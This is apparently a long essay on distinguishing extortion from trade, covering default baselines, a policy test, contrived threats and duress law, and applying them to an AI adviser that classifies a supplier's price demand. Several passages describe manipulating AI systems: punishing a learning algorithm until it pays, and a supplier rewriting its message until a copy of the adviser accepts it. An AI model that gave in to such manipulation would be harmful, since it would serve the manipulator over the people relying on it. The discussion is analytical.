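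Mere threats that would work are hard to find, though. If the victim prefers the default to surrender, and execution leaves her no worse off than the default, she does better to resist even when she is certain that the threatener will follow through. A haggler's threat to walk away works only if the customer would rather pay his price than have no deal. If the default is no deal, she therefore prefers paying to the default, and he has not threatened her in Armstrong's sense. If the default is a deal at the usual price, both paying more and having no deal are worse for her than the default, and the haggler may be an extorter. The tree therefore cannot classify hard bargaining until someone has chosen the default.

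Armstrong stresses that the conditions have nothing to do with fairness. People can extort fair treatment, and on some views of the default, many of the civil rights movement's boycotts would count as extortion.

### Disputes over the default

Armstrong thinks extortion is hard to identify in practice largely because people disagree about the default. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviets thought it was that countries were free to station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. Once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default was arguably nuclear war, and practically nothing counts as extortion compared with that.

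In a dispute over a pay cut, a union may say that the default is the company's long-standing policy of decent pay. Management may answer that the default is staying profitable, which means lower pay in a declining industry. If they then agree on the outline of a deal, it is unclear whether that outline becomes the default for the rest of the talks.

Negotiators also try to shift the default in their favour. One might say that he is happy with the terms himself but can't be sure of controlling his army when it arrives. He then appears to be asking for help in restraining the army rather than making a threat.

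In another of Armstrong's cases, two people must trade food for water or die. Neither would ever choose death, so Armstrong asks whether the no-deal outcome can be a default if it will never realistically happen. If it cannot, the default must be some trade that keeps both alive, and a person who holds out for more than that may be an extorter.

Armstrong concludes that norms, spoken or unspoken, often create defaults, so extortion is clearest when the extorter also violates a norm or someone's trust. He adds that settling on a default matters more than finding exactly the right one, because people can adjust once they know what it is. This is plausible for a legal rule or a trade custom that both sides know in advance. The advice would not have helped much in 1962, because each superpower could cite a rule that suited it.

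### The policy test

The payoffs after a demand do not distinguish extortion from trade. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes two people with $10,000 each. One can press a button that would cost her $500 and destroy all of the other's money, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Any payment below $10,000 leaves both of them better off than if she pressed the button, just as any price between a seller's minimum and a buyer's maximum benefits both sides. The difference lies in what other people learn from the transaction, since giving in encourages them to try extortion too, while a successful bargain encourages them to come and trade.

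Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, states a test based on this difference in the discussion of his post *Implicit extortion*. You are dealing with extortion if you are worse off when other people expect you to pay, and with trade if you are better off. This is the policy test, though Christiano allows that there may be better definitions. Let *A* be how well the target fares if others expect her to accept proposals of some kind *K*, and *R* how well she fares if they expect her to refuse. Proposals of kind *K* are extortion if *R* > *A*, and trade if *A* > *R*.

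Paying costs the shop 30, and refusing today costs it 100. But if the racketeer knew that the shop never pays, he would have no reason to threaten it, and it would lose nothing. *R* is therefore 0 and *A* is −30, or worse if other racketeers hear about the payment. The demand is extortion even though paying may be the shop's best choice today, as it was for Bob's agent.

A critic replied that the distinction between extortion and trade was not clear, since nobody pays without expecting to be better off than if they had not. He asked Christiano to classify three demands: $5 for a hamburger, $60 to keep a lock off your storage unit, and a daily tip without which your latte might be made with a little less care. The hamburger is easy to classify as trade, because someone known never to pay for hamburgers doesn't get any. The lock depends on who is asking. If the $60 is rent, people known not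 to pay it will find it hard to rent a unit, but if a stranger with a padlock is demanding it, he would leave those people alone. The latte depends on whether tips buy extra care or only stop the barista from being careless on purpose.

Supporters of the policy test prefer it to asking about a default because the word "default" draws attention to norms, which they think are the wrong place to start. They ask what the proposer would have done if he had thought no deal was possible, and norms matter mainly where they affect the answer. This makes the negotiator with the unruly army easier to understand. He is making a factual claim about what will happen without a concession, and he has a motive to exaggerate it, as a seller does with the value of his goods.

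The relevant change is in what the proposer believes about the target, not in whether he makes the proposal. Suppose a man buys a politician's love letters to sell them back to her. If he lost his nerve on the morning of the meeting, he might sell them to a newspaper to recover his money. But if he had never expected her to pay, he would not have bought them. Only a comparison with the second case shows how much worse off her reputation for paying has made her.

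### A default by another name

Armstrong answered that this counterfactual is just another word for a default, and that it could be hard to evaluate honestly. He makes a similar point with an example in *Semi open thread blackmail*. A builder agrees to make a car for £100. The contract does not mention the colour, because black paint costs £1 and green paint costs £150, and the customer assumes that nobody would spend £150 to paint a £100 car. The builder then commits to painting it green, at a huge loss, unless the customer pays another £10.

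One reader called this blackmail because the builder would have no motive to use green paint if the customer were a rock. Armstrong replied that defining the rock is like defining the disagreement point, which in bargaining theory is what each side gets if they don't agree. He asked what we would say about an automated rock that offered £10 whenever anyone mentioned green paint.

The objection has force. A rock that never paid for anything would not have ordered a car, so the reader must have meant a rock that pays the £100 and ignores the demand for £10. To describe that rock, we must already know which payment the customer owes. But the policy test still changes the question to how the builder would treat customers with various reputations, and there can be evidence about that even when people disagree about how he ought to treat them.

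Courts already look for evidence of this kind, according to the law professor Einer Elhauge in *Contrived Threats v. Uncontrived Warnings* (2015). He calls a threat contrived if the threatened action would not have occurred had it been impossible to make a threat. If the action would have occurred anyway, the statement is an uncontrived warning. The builder's threat is contrived, because without the chance of an extra £10 he would have bought the black paint. But suppose, as another reader suggested, that he has a bucket of green paint about to go bad and would have to spend £9 driving to the shop for black. He might then have used the green paint anyway, in which case he is giving the customer a warning. The extra £10 would only cover the drive and the black paint, so the builder would break even, but a customer who dislikes green enough would benefit from the chance to pay.

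Elhauge argues that this is why the law should treat the two differently. If the law stopped people from making contrived threats, the original contract would continue, whereas stopping uncontrived warnings would mean that the threatened action happened without the other party getting a chance to prevent it. He finds the same idea in American contract law, which sometimes requires an "objectively demonstrable reason" for changing a contract. A 17 per cent rise in costs that the contract did not adequately cover can be such a reason. A judge can check a rise in costs without deciding what a fair price would be.

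Elhauge's test is a predictive baseline, but it starts the prediction before the chance to make a threat could have influenced anyone. He contrasts it with the economist Thomas Schelling's approach, which starts just before the threat. The difference matters for the man who bought the love letters. Just before he approached the politician, he already owned them and might well have sold them to a newspaper, but he would not have owned them if he could never have threatened her.

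### How widely to draw a kind of proposal

The policy test applies to kinds of proposals, and its result can depend on which kind we choose. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and the seller asks for 90. The seller would accept 50 if he were sure he could not get more.

| What the seller believes | Result | What the buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer will pay 90 | Sale at 90 | 10 |
| The buyer refuses any price above 50 | Sale at 50 | 50 |
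| The buyer never buys | No sale | 0 |

The same proposal can count as trade or extortion, depending on which kind of proposal we take it to be. If the kind is "offers to sell", the buyer does better when he is known to accept such proposals, so the seller is trading. If the kind is "offers to sell at more than 50", the buyer gains 50 when he is known to refuse such proposals and only 10 when he is known to accept them, so the seller is extorting him.

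There is also nothing special about 50. Suppose the item cost the seller 20. A buyer known to refuse any price above 25 would gain 75, so a price of 50 would also be extortion if described narrowly enough. The seller would gain from being known to refuse anything below 90, so he can likewise describe the buyer's bid of 50 as extortion. Everyone would like their trading partners to ask for less, but that does not make those partners extorters.

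One possible repair is to define the kind of proposal by what the proposer offers to do or refrain from doing, regardless of the price. We would then ask how the target would fare if known to pay nothing for it. The seller is trading because the buyer would not get the item, while the racketeer is extorting because the shop would not have a fire. This fits the idea of a proposer who believes that no deal is possible, and it leaves the question of whether 90 is too high a price to theories of fair bargaining. The drawback is that an outrageous price can never turn a sale into extortion, even if the buyer will die without the goods.

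The repair does not settle the case of the green car, because the result depends on which of the customer's policies we consider. If he were known to pay nothing for cars, he would have no car, so the builder counts as trading. But if he were known to pay nothing extra for a sensible colour, he would have a black car, so the builder counts as extorting him. To choose between these descriptions, we must decide whether the contract already entitled him to a car in a sensible colour, which is the kind of question the policy test was supposed to make unnecessary.

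### The photographer in the park

Armstrong's other example is a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells the couple the pictures for a lot of money. At first this looks like the purest blackmail, but if he was photographing other people and the couple happened to be in the shot, he could say that he is suppressing a picture to help them and charging for the service.

If he would otherwise have published the picture, the policy test supports him. He would publish the picture of a couple known never to pay, so the couple are better off if he expects them to pay. Armstrong asks whether an unreasonable fee makes a difference, and it does not under the version of the test that ignores price.

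Now suppose he waits in places where lovers often meet because he hopes to sell them their pictures. If couples never paid, he would photograph something else, so this is extortion. The pictures, the fee and the conversation could be the same as before, and only his reason for being in the park has changed.

The reputation that matters here is that of couples in general, not of this particular couple. The photographer goes to the park without knowing who will walk past, because couples tend to pay. Once he has the pictures, a couple known for refusing might persuade him to delete them, or he might publish them as an example to others. Their refusal would help future couples much more than it would help them.

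In Armstrong's last variation, the photographer does not plan to catch anyone. Photographers who work elsewhere cannot make a profit and change jobs, so only those who happen to like the park stay in business. They would have gone out of business too if couples never paid, so for couples as a group the practice is extortion, even though no photographer intended it. Elhauge's test does not depend on purpose either, but many people would hesitate to call someone an extorter for happening to work in the only place where photography is profitable.

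The example also suggests an answer to a puzzle described in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*. It can be lawful either to reveal a celebrity's secret or to keep it, so it is unclear why charging her for keeping it should be a crime. The policy test suggests that payment gives people a reason to look for secrets, but it does not explain why we might object to the accidental photographer. Elhauge explains this by pointing out that some agreements harm third parties even when nobody has made a contrived threat. For example, the couple's spouses may have an interest in seeing the picture.

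### Chores, handbags and hostages

Two people share a flat and care almost equally about keeping it clean. One of them has been doing all the chores, and she announces that she will stop unless her flatmate does half. If he had convinced her long ago that he would never do any, she would have seen no point in an ultimatum and might have gone on cleaning. He would have gained from being known to refuse, so by the policy test she is extorting him.

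That seems wrong, because she is only asking him to do his share. A defender of the test can question the prediction. If she had known he would never help, she might have moved out, evicted him, or stopped cleaning anyway because she preferred a dirty and fair household to a clean and unfair one. In any of those cases his reputation for refusing would gain him little, and the verdict might change. But then whether a flatmate who makes this demand counts as an extorter depends on whether she would have been patient enough to put up with his refusal.

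*Semi open thread blackmail* shows how custom can make one sentence sound like an offer and another sound like blackmail, even when they promise nearly the same things. "If you do the dishes, I will do the laundry" sounds like an offer when nobody knows whose turn it is to do what, but "Unless you do the dishes, I won't do the laundry" sounds like blackmail when custom already assigns the laundry to the speaker.

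Self-defence is a worse problem for the test. A woman will kick, scratch and shout if someone tries to snatch her handbag. A thief would gain from convincing her that he will take it however much she resists, since she might then not bother. A hostage-taker would likewise gain from convincing the police that no threat will move him. By the policy test, the woman is extorting good behaviour from the thief, and the police are extorting the hostage's release. Most people would reply that the woman is only protecting what she has a right to keep, but that reply relies on rights, which the test was meant to avoid.

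*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests separating retaliation from extortion, without starting from rights, by whether a practice makes the average person better or worse off than they would be without it. Most people are better off living where victims of theft fight back and worse off living where racketeers burn shops. The same reasoning applies to laws that punish bystanders for failing to rescue someone. A pure egoist would walk past by default, so the punishment is technically extortion, but most people have reason to support it because they may need rescuing one day.

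This is a more attractive account of which threats are legitimate, but the policy test is about something different, namely whether the target would gain from a reputation for refusing. Thieves and lazy flatmates often would, and an adviser that used only this test would tell them that such a reputation would benefit them.

### Extortion and brinkmanship

The policy test assumes that a threatener leaves known refusers alone. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, another of Armstrong's posts, explains why he might not. Armstrong imagines an extorter with twenty targets. If one resists, the extorter can carry out his threat against that one to frighten the other nineteen. He may even want someone to resist, because full payment from nineteen can be worth more to him than grudging, partial payment from all twenty.

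With the earlier figures, a fire costs the racketeer 10, and the other nineteen shops pay him 570. Burning a shop that he knows will never pay is therefore worthwhile if it keeps the others paying. That shop loses 100 if it is known to refuse and would lose only 30 if it were known to pay, so the policy test, applied to one shop at a time, classifies his demand as trade. If all twenty shops were known never to pay, none of them would lose anything, so for the shops as a group the same demands are extortion. Elhauge's test avoids this problem. The racketeer would have no reason to burn any shop if he could not make threats, so his threat is contrived even against a shop that he would burn for refusing.

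Armstrong contrasts extortion with brinkmanship, which he describes as threatening to wreck a deal unless the other side improves its terms. He admits that he uses neither word in quite its ordinary sense. Someone who burns a shop to show that his threats are serious gains a useful reputation, but someone who wrecks a partnership for the same reason gets fewer and worse offers from other possible partners, who are free to stay away. A target of brinkmanship can therefore credibly refuse unfair terms, knowing that the other side gains nothing by walking out.

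The number of parties also matters. When many terrorists face one government, the government has a strong reason to refuse, because every concession encourages the other terrorists. The terrorists, meanwhile, have no other target to impress by carrying out a threat. When two superpowers face only each other, Armstrong thinks extortion and brinkmanship are essentially the same. When there are many parties on both sides, extorters want a reputation for carrying out threats, targets want a reputation for resisting them, and the outcome is hard to predict.

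A reader objected that a dominant buyer, such as Walmart, had done well by dealing only with suppliers who offered very low prices, which looks like brinkmanship. Armstrong replied that this was closer to extortion, because threatening not to buy from a small supplier with no other possible customer amounts to threatening to ruin it.

The reader was not convinced, since refusing a supplier costs Walmart nothing if it can easily find another. Armstrong answered with an example in which investigating a supplier costs Walmart $1 and no supplier will go below $10. Walmart has already investigated one that will not go below $10.50. It refuses and publicises the refusal, although finding a replacement will cost it at least $11. It has given up at least 50 cents to gain a reputation that will frighten other suppliers. In the discussion of the post, this is what distinguishes extortion, because the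 threatener gains by carrying out the threat even against someone who was certain to refuse.

That is nearly the reverse of the policy test, under which an extorter has no reason to threaten someone who is certain to refuse. The supplier who asks $10.50 gains nothing from a reputation for firmness, because Walmart still won't buy from it. Suppliers might gain if all of them were known to hold out for $10.50. But they might lose the business to a new firm that accepts $10, in which case Walmart would only have been looking for the best price.

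### Imagining a different reputation

To apply the policy test, the target must work out what other people would have done if they had believed something different about her. She usually does this after the proposal has arrived, when their actual beliefs have already influenced what they did. The racketeer may have hired men and bought petrol because he thought the shop would pay. If he had changed his mind only yesterday, he might still have used the petrol, whereas if he had changed it a year ago, he might have gone into another business.

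She also has to decide what else would have been different if her shop had been known for never paying under pressure. She might have found it harder to get a lease, because landlords sometimes have to press for the rent. The simple calculation leaves out any harm this reputation would have done to her dealings with legitimate creditors.

Even if the threatener and the target knew each other perfectly, that might not help. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents who can simulate each other exactly, and finds no obvious solution. The threatener might see that the target never gives in, and make no threat. Or the target might see that the threatener has already committed himself to carrying out the threat, and give in. The policy test looks at how the threatener would respond to the target's reputation, but a threatener can apply the same test to his own reputation. If the seller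 in the earlier example is known never to accept less than 90, a buyer known to refuse any price above 50 gains nothing.

The supposition is puzzling when the agent is a computer program. If the program will in fact pay, supposing that it refuses may mean supposing that a fixed calculation has a different result. Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, represents this as supposing something mathematically false. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that makes the other choice. Such agents could exist, so this doesn't require supposing anything impossible. It is also close to what the policy test needs, since the test concerns how people treat different kinds of agents. But Schwarz thinks that functional decision theory gives "insane recommendations"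 in a case of blackmail. A victim who has already received the demand cannot make it disappear by refusing, however much she would have gained from being known to refuse.

*Implicit extortion* describes a manipulator who says nothing but harms the target whenever it does not act as he wishes. Suppose he wants $100 from a learning algorithm on ten occasions, and it pays nine times and refuses once to see what happens. After the refusal, he spends $500 to cause it $150 of trouble. He has collected $900, so he is still $400 ahead, and the algorithm has learned that refusing costs more than paying. It has not learned what would happen if everyone expected it to refuse, because a single refusal does not create that expectation. Christiano argues that the harm from a reputation for paying may appear too slowly for such an algorithm to connect it with the payments.

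A human would recognise a daily demand followed by a cyberattack as a threat, but other cases are less obvious. In another of Christiano's examples, a smear campaign that looks like a popular protest follows every change to a company's product. The company may not be able to tell whether someone is punishing it to stop the changes or its customers really dislike them. If customers do dislike the changes, a reputation for ignoring complaints will only drive more customers away.

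## What would an adviser need to know and be able to do to classify a proposal?

A pump maker buys all its castings from one supplier. On Monday the supplier's sales agent writes, "Pay 15 per cent more or shipments stop on Friday." The pump maker had planned to spend another $400,000 on castings this year, so the increase would cost it $60,000. If shipments stop, it will lose $200,000 before it can find castings elsewhere. It forwards the message to its AI adviser and asks whether this is a threat.

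Suppose first that no contract covers future shipments, that the supplier makes a modest profit at the old price, and that it has never asked for an increase before. Measured in thousands of dollars relative to continued supply at the old price, *c* is −60 and *r* is −200. If the supplier had known that the buyer would never pay more, it would probably have kept shipping, because it would still have made a profit. So *b* is 0 on the predictive baseline, and the message is a threat. But without a contract, the buyer has no legal right to next month's castings at any price. If legal rights set the moral baseline, *b* is −200 and the message is an offer.

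### Reading the message

Sales agents are rarely so blunt. A more likely message is "In view of market conditions, we will need to agree revised pricing before we can release Friday's shipment." This leaves out what happens if the buyer refuses. The supplier might stop for good, hold back one shipment, or give way after a day's argument. The adviser has to work out what follows from accepting and from refusing before it can compare *r* with anything. It also has to ask what the extra money buys, because the supplier could still stop shipments in March.

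In *Austin Instrument v Loral Corp* (1971), the judges of the New York Court of Appeals disagreed, even after a full trial, about whether Austin had threatened Loral. Austin made gear parts that Loral needed for navy radar sets. According to the majority, Austin told Loral in July 1966 that it would stop deliveries unless Loral paid more, including for parts already delivered, and gave Austin the whole order for a second navy contract. The dissent recounts Austin's version, in which Austin made no threat and only asked Loral to allow for Austin's usual holiday closure. Loral won by four votes to three.

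Unlike a judge, an adviser can ask the supplier before Friday, "Will you ship this week at the present price while we talk?" The question is easy to send, and although the answer may be false, a supplier that says yes has withdrawn most of its threat. The adviser should also find out whether the sales agent has the authority to stop shipments. If the agent is a program that sends the same sentence to a hundred customers to see who pays, perhaps nobody at the supplier has decided what to do about those who don't.

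### What the supplier would have done

The predictive baseline depends on what the supplier would have done with no hope of getting more money, not on what it will do on Friday if the buyer refuses. Elhauge (2016) explains in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* why the two can differ. Once the supplier has made its demand, it may stop shipments to avoid looking weak to other customers. Or it may hold castings back one day at a time, expecting the buyer to give in before the stoppage costs the supplier much. The adviser could therefore be 90 per cent sure that shipments will stop and still conclude that they would have continued if the supplier had never been able to make a threat.

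*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* lists facts to find out about a gunman, such as the damage he can do, his incentives to carry out his threat, and the evidence of his intentions. The same facts about the supplier would help the adviser predict what will happen on Friday. To estimate what would have happened without the demand, the adviser should also find out the supplier's profit margin, whether anyone else wants the castings, and how the supplier has treated customers who refused an increase.

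Suppose the supplier raises its prices every January, and it is January. On the predictive baseline, the message is an offer if the usual increase is about 15 per cent and the supplier always stops shipping to customers who won't pay it. A buyer who refused could then have expected to lose its castings, so *b* is −200. But if the usual increase is 4 per cent, the message is still a threat, because the buyer could have expected to keep its castings for an extra $16,000, and refusing the larger demand leaves it much worse off than that. It is also a threat if the supplier has always backed down when customers complained, because the buyer had no reason to expect a stoppage. The adviser therefore needs to know what happened to the customers who refused, as well as what the others paid.

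Suppose instead that the supplier would go bankrupt at the old price. Shipments would then stop whether or not anyone asked for more money, so the supplier is warning the buyer about the closure and offering a way to prevent it. But if the supplier could survive until spring, bankruptcy does not explain why shipments have to stop on Friday.

An adviser also needs to know how likely the harm would be without the proposal. Elhauge discusses a couple who had agreed to buy a new house and then decided to divorce. They told the developer that unless it cancelled the sale, they would go through with it and resell to someone chosen to lower the value of the neighbouring land. They might have sold to such a person anyway, but Elhauge counts the threat as contrived because they proposed to turn a chance into a certainty. If our supplier has an even chance of closing at the old price, *b* is −100.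 "Shipments stop on Friday" is then a threat, because it means *r* is −200, which is worse than *b*. If the supplier instead says "There is an even chance that we will have to close", *r* is also −100, so the statement is a warning, which the buyer should be glad to get if $60,000 would keep the supplier open.

### What the buyer has a right to

Two proposals can threaten the same loss and differ only in what the proposer is entitled to do. *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) uses a pair of cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. In the first, a man tells the owner of a struggling club that he will stop coming unless he is let into the VIP area. In the second, he says he will spread false rumours if he is refused. Either action would cost the club $1,000, so the owner is under the same pressure, but Kiener and Patterson think the owner's consent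 is valid only in the first case. A customer is entitled to take his money elsewhere but not to spread false rumours.

Suppose a contract fixes the price of the castings until December. Legal rights now put *b* at 0, so the message is a threat on that baseline. The predictive baseline usually gives the same answer, because most suppliers would rather keep a profitable contract than break it. Elhauge uses an American case from 1902 to show how the two baselines can differ. Fishermen had agreed to work a season in Alaska for $50 plus two cents for each salmon. Once they were there and the company could not replace them in time, they demanded $100. They would have lost their wages and their passage home if they had stopped work, so Elhauge concludes that they would have kept fishing had they been unable to make the threat. He then imagines that another firm in Alaska had offered them $90. They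 would have left for the better pay, so telling their employer that they would leave unless it paid more would have been a warning, although they had no more right to leave than before. Our supplier is in the same position if another customer offers it 10 per cent more for Friday's castings and it doesn't expect to pay much in damages.

The adviser has to read more than the price in a contract to know what the buyer is entitled to. If the contract already says how the price will rise when costs go up by more than 10 per cent, a supplier that cites a 17 per cent rise is asking for more than the formula gives it. Elhauge thinks the supplier's claim that it must otherwise stop shipments would look contrived. The adviser also has to know the law of sales. According to an official comment published by the Hawaii State Legislature, a change to a contract is ineffective if one side extorts it "without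 legitimate commercial reason". But a market shift that would make the supplier lose money on the contract may count as such a reason, even when it would not excuse the supplier from performing. A supplier facing bankruptcy might therefore be entitled to ask for the increase but not to stop shipments.

Courts also consider more than whether a proposal is a threat. The New York Court of Appeals called Austin's threat to break its contract wrongful, but to prove duress, Loral also had to show that it could not get the gears elsewhere and that an ordinary lawsuit would not have been an adequate remedy. Loral had contacted all ten manufacturers on its approved list, and none could start deliveries in time.

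No contract protected Times Travel, the buyer in the UK Supreme Court case *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). The agency sold tickets to and from Pakistan, and only one airline operated the flights. The airline cut the agency's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice that it would end their arrangement. It was entitled to do both. To stay in business, Times Travel agreed to give up its claims to commission it said the airline owed. The judges unanimously refused to undo the agreement, although nobody disputed that the agency had had no reasonable alternative.

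### How the buyer came to depend on the supplier

In *Just Bargains*, Gauthier borrows a useful method from the law professor Mark Kelman. The method is to rank the two available outcomes together with a better one that is no longer available, and then ask what ruled it out. The buyer would most like castings at the old price, then castings at the new price, then none. If the old price is impossible because iron has become more expensive, the supplier is only passing on a higher cost. But if the supplier made it impossible by buying up the other foundries, the buyer may reasonably say that the supplier created the problem it is now charging to solve.

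Suppose it did buy them, and now charges every customer the higher price and turns away those who won't pay. The message is an offer if the prediction starts from last week, because refusing leaves the buyer no worse off than it could have expected. If the prediction starts before the purchases, when the buyer could have gone to another foundry, the message is a threat. The purchases also meet Zimmerman's condition for a coercive offer if they count as actively keeping the buyer from a better situation.

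Lord Burrows would ask a similar question in law. In the Times Travel case, he held that a lawful threat is illegitimate if the threatener deliberately created or increased the other side's vulnerability and also made the demand in bad faith. The airline's threat was not illegitimate under this test because the airline genuinely believed it did not owe the commission. The other four judges looked instead for the kind of reprehensible conduct that earlier courts had condemned, and did not think the airline's honest belief should be decisive.

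To apply any of these tests, the adviser would need to know why the supplier bought the other foundries. If their owners were retiring and the supplier wanted their furnaces, it would have bought them anyway. If it bought them to make demands like this one, the threat is still contrived under Elhauge's test. The buyer may also have contributed to its own dependence, for instance by dropping a second supplier to get a discount.

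The table shows how each fact changes the verdict. It applies the policy test to demands for more than the old price.

| Fact about the supplier | Predictive baseline | Moral baseline, set by legal rights | Policy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract, and a profit at the old price | Threat | Offer | Extortion |
| A contract fixes the price | Threat, unless it would have broken the contract anyway | Threat | Extortion, with the same exception |
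| It raises prices by 15 per cent every January and drops customers who refuse | Offer | Offer | Trade |
| It would go bankrupt by Friday at the old price | Warning | Offer | Trade |
| It bought up its rivals and now charges everyone more | Offer, counting from last week; threat, counting from before the purchases | Offer, unless the purchases violated the buyer's rights | Trade for one buyer; probably extortion for its customers as a group |

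To fill in a row of this table for a real message, an adviser must be able to:

- reconstruct both conditionals from vague wording;
- predict what the proposer would have done without any hope of compliance;
- trace how the target came to depend on the proposer;
- know the relevant contracts, laws and customs.

To turn the row into a single verdict, it must also be able to:

- choose between baselines that conflict;
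- state how uncertain it is, and decline to classify when the uncertainty is too great.

### Facts, values and strategy

Some of the difficulty is factual, and an adviser with more information and better forecasts can reduce it. The supplier's accounts would show whether it is close to bankruptcy, and a few calls to other customers would show whether they received the same letter. But nobody can observe what this supplier would have done this week if it had no hope of an increase, so the adviser can only give a probability.

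Other disagreements persist even when everyone has the same facts. Kiener and Patterson describe a manufacturer whose machine breaks down in the middle of a government contract. Its regular supplier has the part, realises how urgent the order is, and demands five times the usual price. They consider this a clear case of coercion, because the supplier exploits the manufacturer's vulnerability to gain something it would otherwise have no claim to. Someone who thinks only rights matter could answer that the supplier neither caused the breakdown nor promised to sell the part at the usual price. Both sides can agree that the supplier would normally have charged a fifth as much, so better forecasting would not settle their disagreement.

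Some moral disagreements have factual parts. Gauthier discusses Wertheimer's example of a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving surgery if her mother becomes his mistress. Wertheimer thinks the offer exploits the mother without coercing her, because she has no right to the millionaire's money and a ban would only take the option away. He treats an employer who demands sex in return for a job differently, partly because employers forbidden to make that demand will still need workers and will have to offer better terms. Gauthier replies that allowing deals like the millionaire's can, over time, worsen the inequality that makes people accept them. An adviser could study what happens when such deals are legal. But Gauthier also says that Wertheimer simply assumes the mother has no right to health care for her child, and studying the effects of a ban would not settle whether she has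 that right.

The supplier can react strategically to the adviser. If the supplier learns that the adviser looks for a record of January increases, it can create one by raising prices for small customers it can afford to lose. If the adviser checks the supplier's accounts, the supplier can move its profits to a parent company and look nearly bankrupt. If the adviser is a commercial product, the supplier can buy a copy and rewrite its message until the copy classifies it as an offer.

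The adviser can give more weight to evidence that would be expensive to fake. For example, a supplier's three-year record of turning away paying customers is more convincing than a letter complaining about the price of iron. But when more money is at stake, the supplier can afford a more expensive deception. The buyer could keep the adviser's methods secret, but then the supplier would not know which demands the buyer will refuse and would have less reason to avoid making them.

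### When the baselines conflict

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that conflicts between baselines may be more common than they first appear, since there are several ways to make a prediction and several moral standards. An adviser unsure which baseline is right could treat this as moral uncertainty and give each one a weight. In the case with no contract, the adviser might be 80 per cent sure that the supplier would have gone on shipping at the old price, and give the predictive baseline a weight of 0.6 and legal rights 0.4. The message is a threat with probability 0.8 on the predictive baseline and 0 on the rights baseline, so the combined figure is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0, or 48 per cent.

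One objection is that this only moves the choice of baseline into the weights. If the predictive baseline had a weight of 0.7, the probability that the message is a threat would be 56 per cent, and the adviser would classify it as probably a threat instead of probably an offer, without anyone having learned anything new about the supplier. The adviser's owner could get any figure between 0 and 80 per cent by choosing the weights. The objection seems right to me in cases like this, where the baselines disagree completely.

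The choice of weights matters less once a contract fixes the price. The message is then certainly a threat under the legal-rights baseline, and the predictive baseline still gives an 80 per cent chance that it is one, so the combined probability is at least 80 per cent whatever the weights. An adviser that reported the whole range would show its principal when the choice of weights matters. It should also keep its uncertainty about the prediction separate from its uncertainty about the weights, because a telephone call to another customer might change the 80 per cent but not the weights.

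Averaging also ignores how bad a mistake would be. The adviser could give more weight to the baseline on which a mistake would be worse, but that requires comparing a violated right with a disappointed expectation, and the two theories provide no common scale for doing so.

A buyer that chooses weights for its own convenience could at least be required to apply them to its own conduct. The pump company sometimes raises the prices of the pumps it sells. If its adviser must judge those increases by the same weights, the company will find it harder to call every supplier an extorter. Applying the weights consistently does not make them correct. The company could instead give its adviser a rule in advance, such as using the contract where there is one and the predictive baseline otherwise. Choosing a rule is also a moral choice, but everyone can see that the company made it.

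Sometimes the adviser should decline to classify a proposal as a threat or an offer. The buyer learns more from "The supplier would probably have gone on shipping, but you have no contract" than from "48 per cent threat". But the buyer still has to answer by Friday, and silence amounts to a refusal, so the adviser should suggest what to do in the meantime, such as asking for another week. It should also avoid being predictable about when it declines, because a supplier that knows vague messages go unclassified will write vaguer ones.

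### Classifying is not deciding

Even if the adviser concludes that the message is a threat, the buyer still has to decide whether to pay. Let *q* be the probability that shipments continue at the old price after a refusal. In thousands of dollars, refusing costs 200(1 − *q*) on average, and paying costs 60. If only this week matters, refusing is better when 200(1 − *q*) is less than 60, that is, when *q* is greater than 0.7. The calculation is the same whether the supplier is an extorter or is honest and close to bankruptcy.

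The classification matters more when the buyer considers future demands. If paying an extorter would bring a second demand of the same size, paying would cost 120, and refusing would be better once *q* exceeded 0.4. Refusing a supplier that really is about to close would not discourage future demands, because the supplier would be gone.

A well-founded verdict of "threat" can also be a reason to pay, because the buyer may be able to recover the money later. Loral agreed to Austin's prices, waited until the last delivery for fear of another stoppage, and then demanded the increases back. The court ruled that Loral was entitled to them. If our buyer has a contract and an even chance of recovering its $60,000, paying costs only $30,000 on average, ignoring legal fees, and refusing is better only if *q* exceeds 0.85.

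A proposal can be a threat even when refusing it is reasonable. If the supplier demanded $190,000, the buyer would do better to refuse as long as *q* was above 0.05, but the higher demand would hardly make the message less of a threat. Kiener and Patterson make a similar point against courts that find duress only where the victim had no reasonable alternative. They argue that a victim may be under duress even when facing two terrible options that are almost equally bad, so that either choice is reasonable.

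Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004), in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, argue that courts can hurt the people they mean to protect. If a supplier really will stop shipping and knows that a court will take back any price increase, it has no reason to accept the buyer's money, and the buyer loses its castings. Elhauge replies that a credible threat may still be contrived, and that a supplier with nothing to gain from a contrived threat would not make it. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's argument is most persuasive on Thursday night, when the supplier has already decided, while Elhauge's applies to a buyer setting its policy for next year.

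An adviser should report its classification separately from its advice on whether to pay. Otherwise it may call a demand an offer merely because paying looks better than refusing. Software can enforce some of this separation. Oesterheld and colleagues built an agent that uses one prompt to detect one kind of threat and a fresh prompt to choose its response.

### Checking an adviser without an answer key

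Testers can start with settled cases, because the hard ones have no agreed verdicts. An adviser should recognise the robber's proposal as a threat and the travel salesman's as an offer. It should also recognise a threat when a supplier breaks a profitable contract simply because the buyer has nowhere else to go.

Court decisions provide harder tests, but they need care. Both lower courts ruled against Loral, so a tester could hardly fail an adviser for agreeing with those courts. In the Alaskan case, some scholars dispute the facts the court relied on. A fair test would state the court's findings and ask what follows from them. It would also change the names, trade and sums, because a language model may reproduce the outcome of a famous case from its training data.

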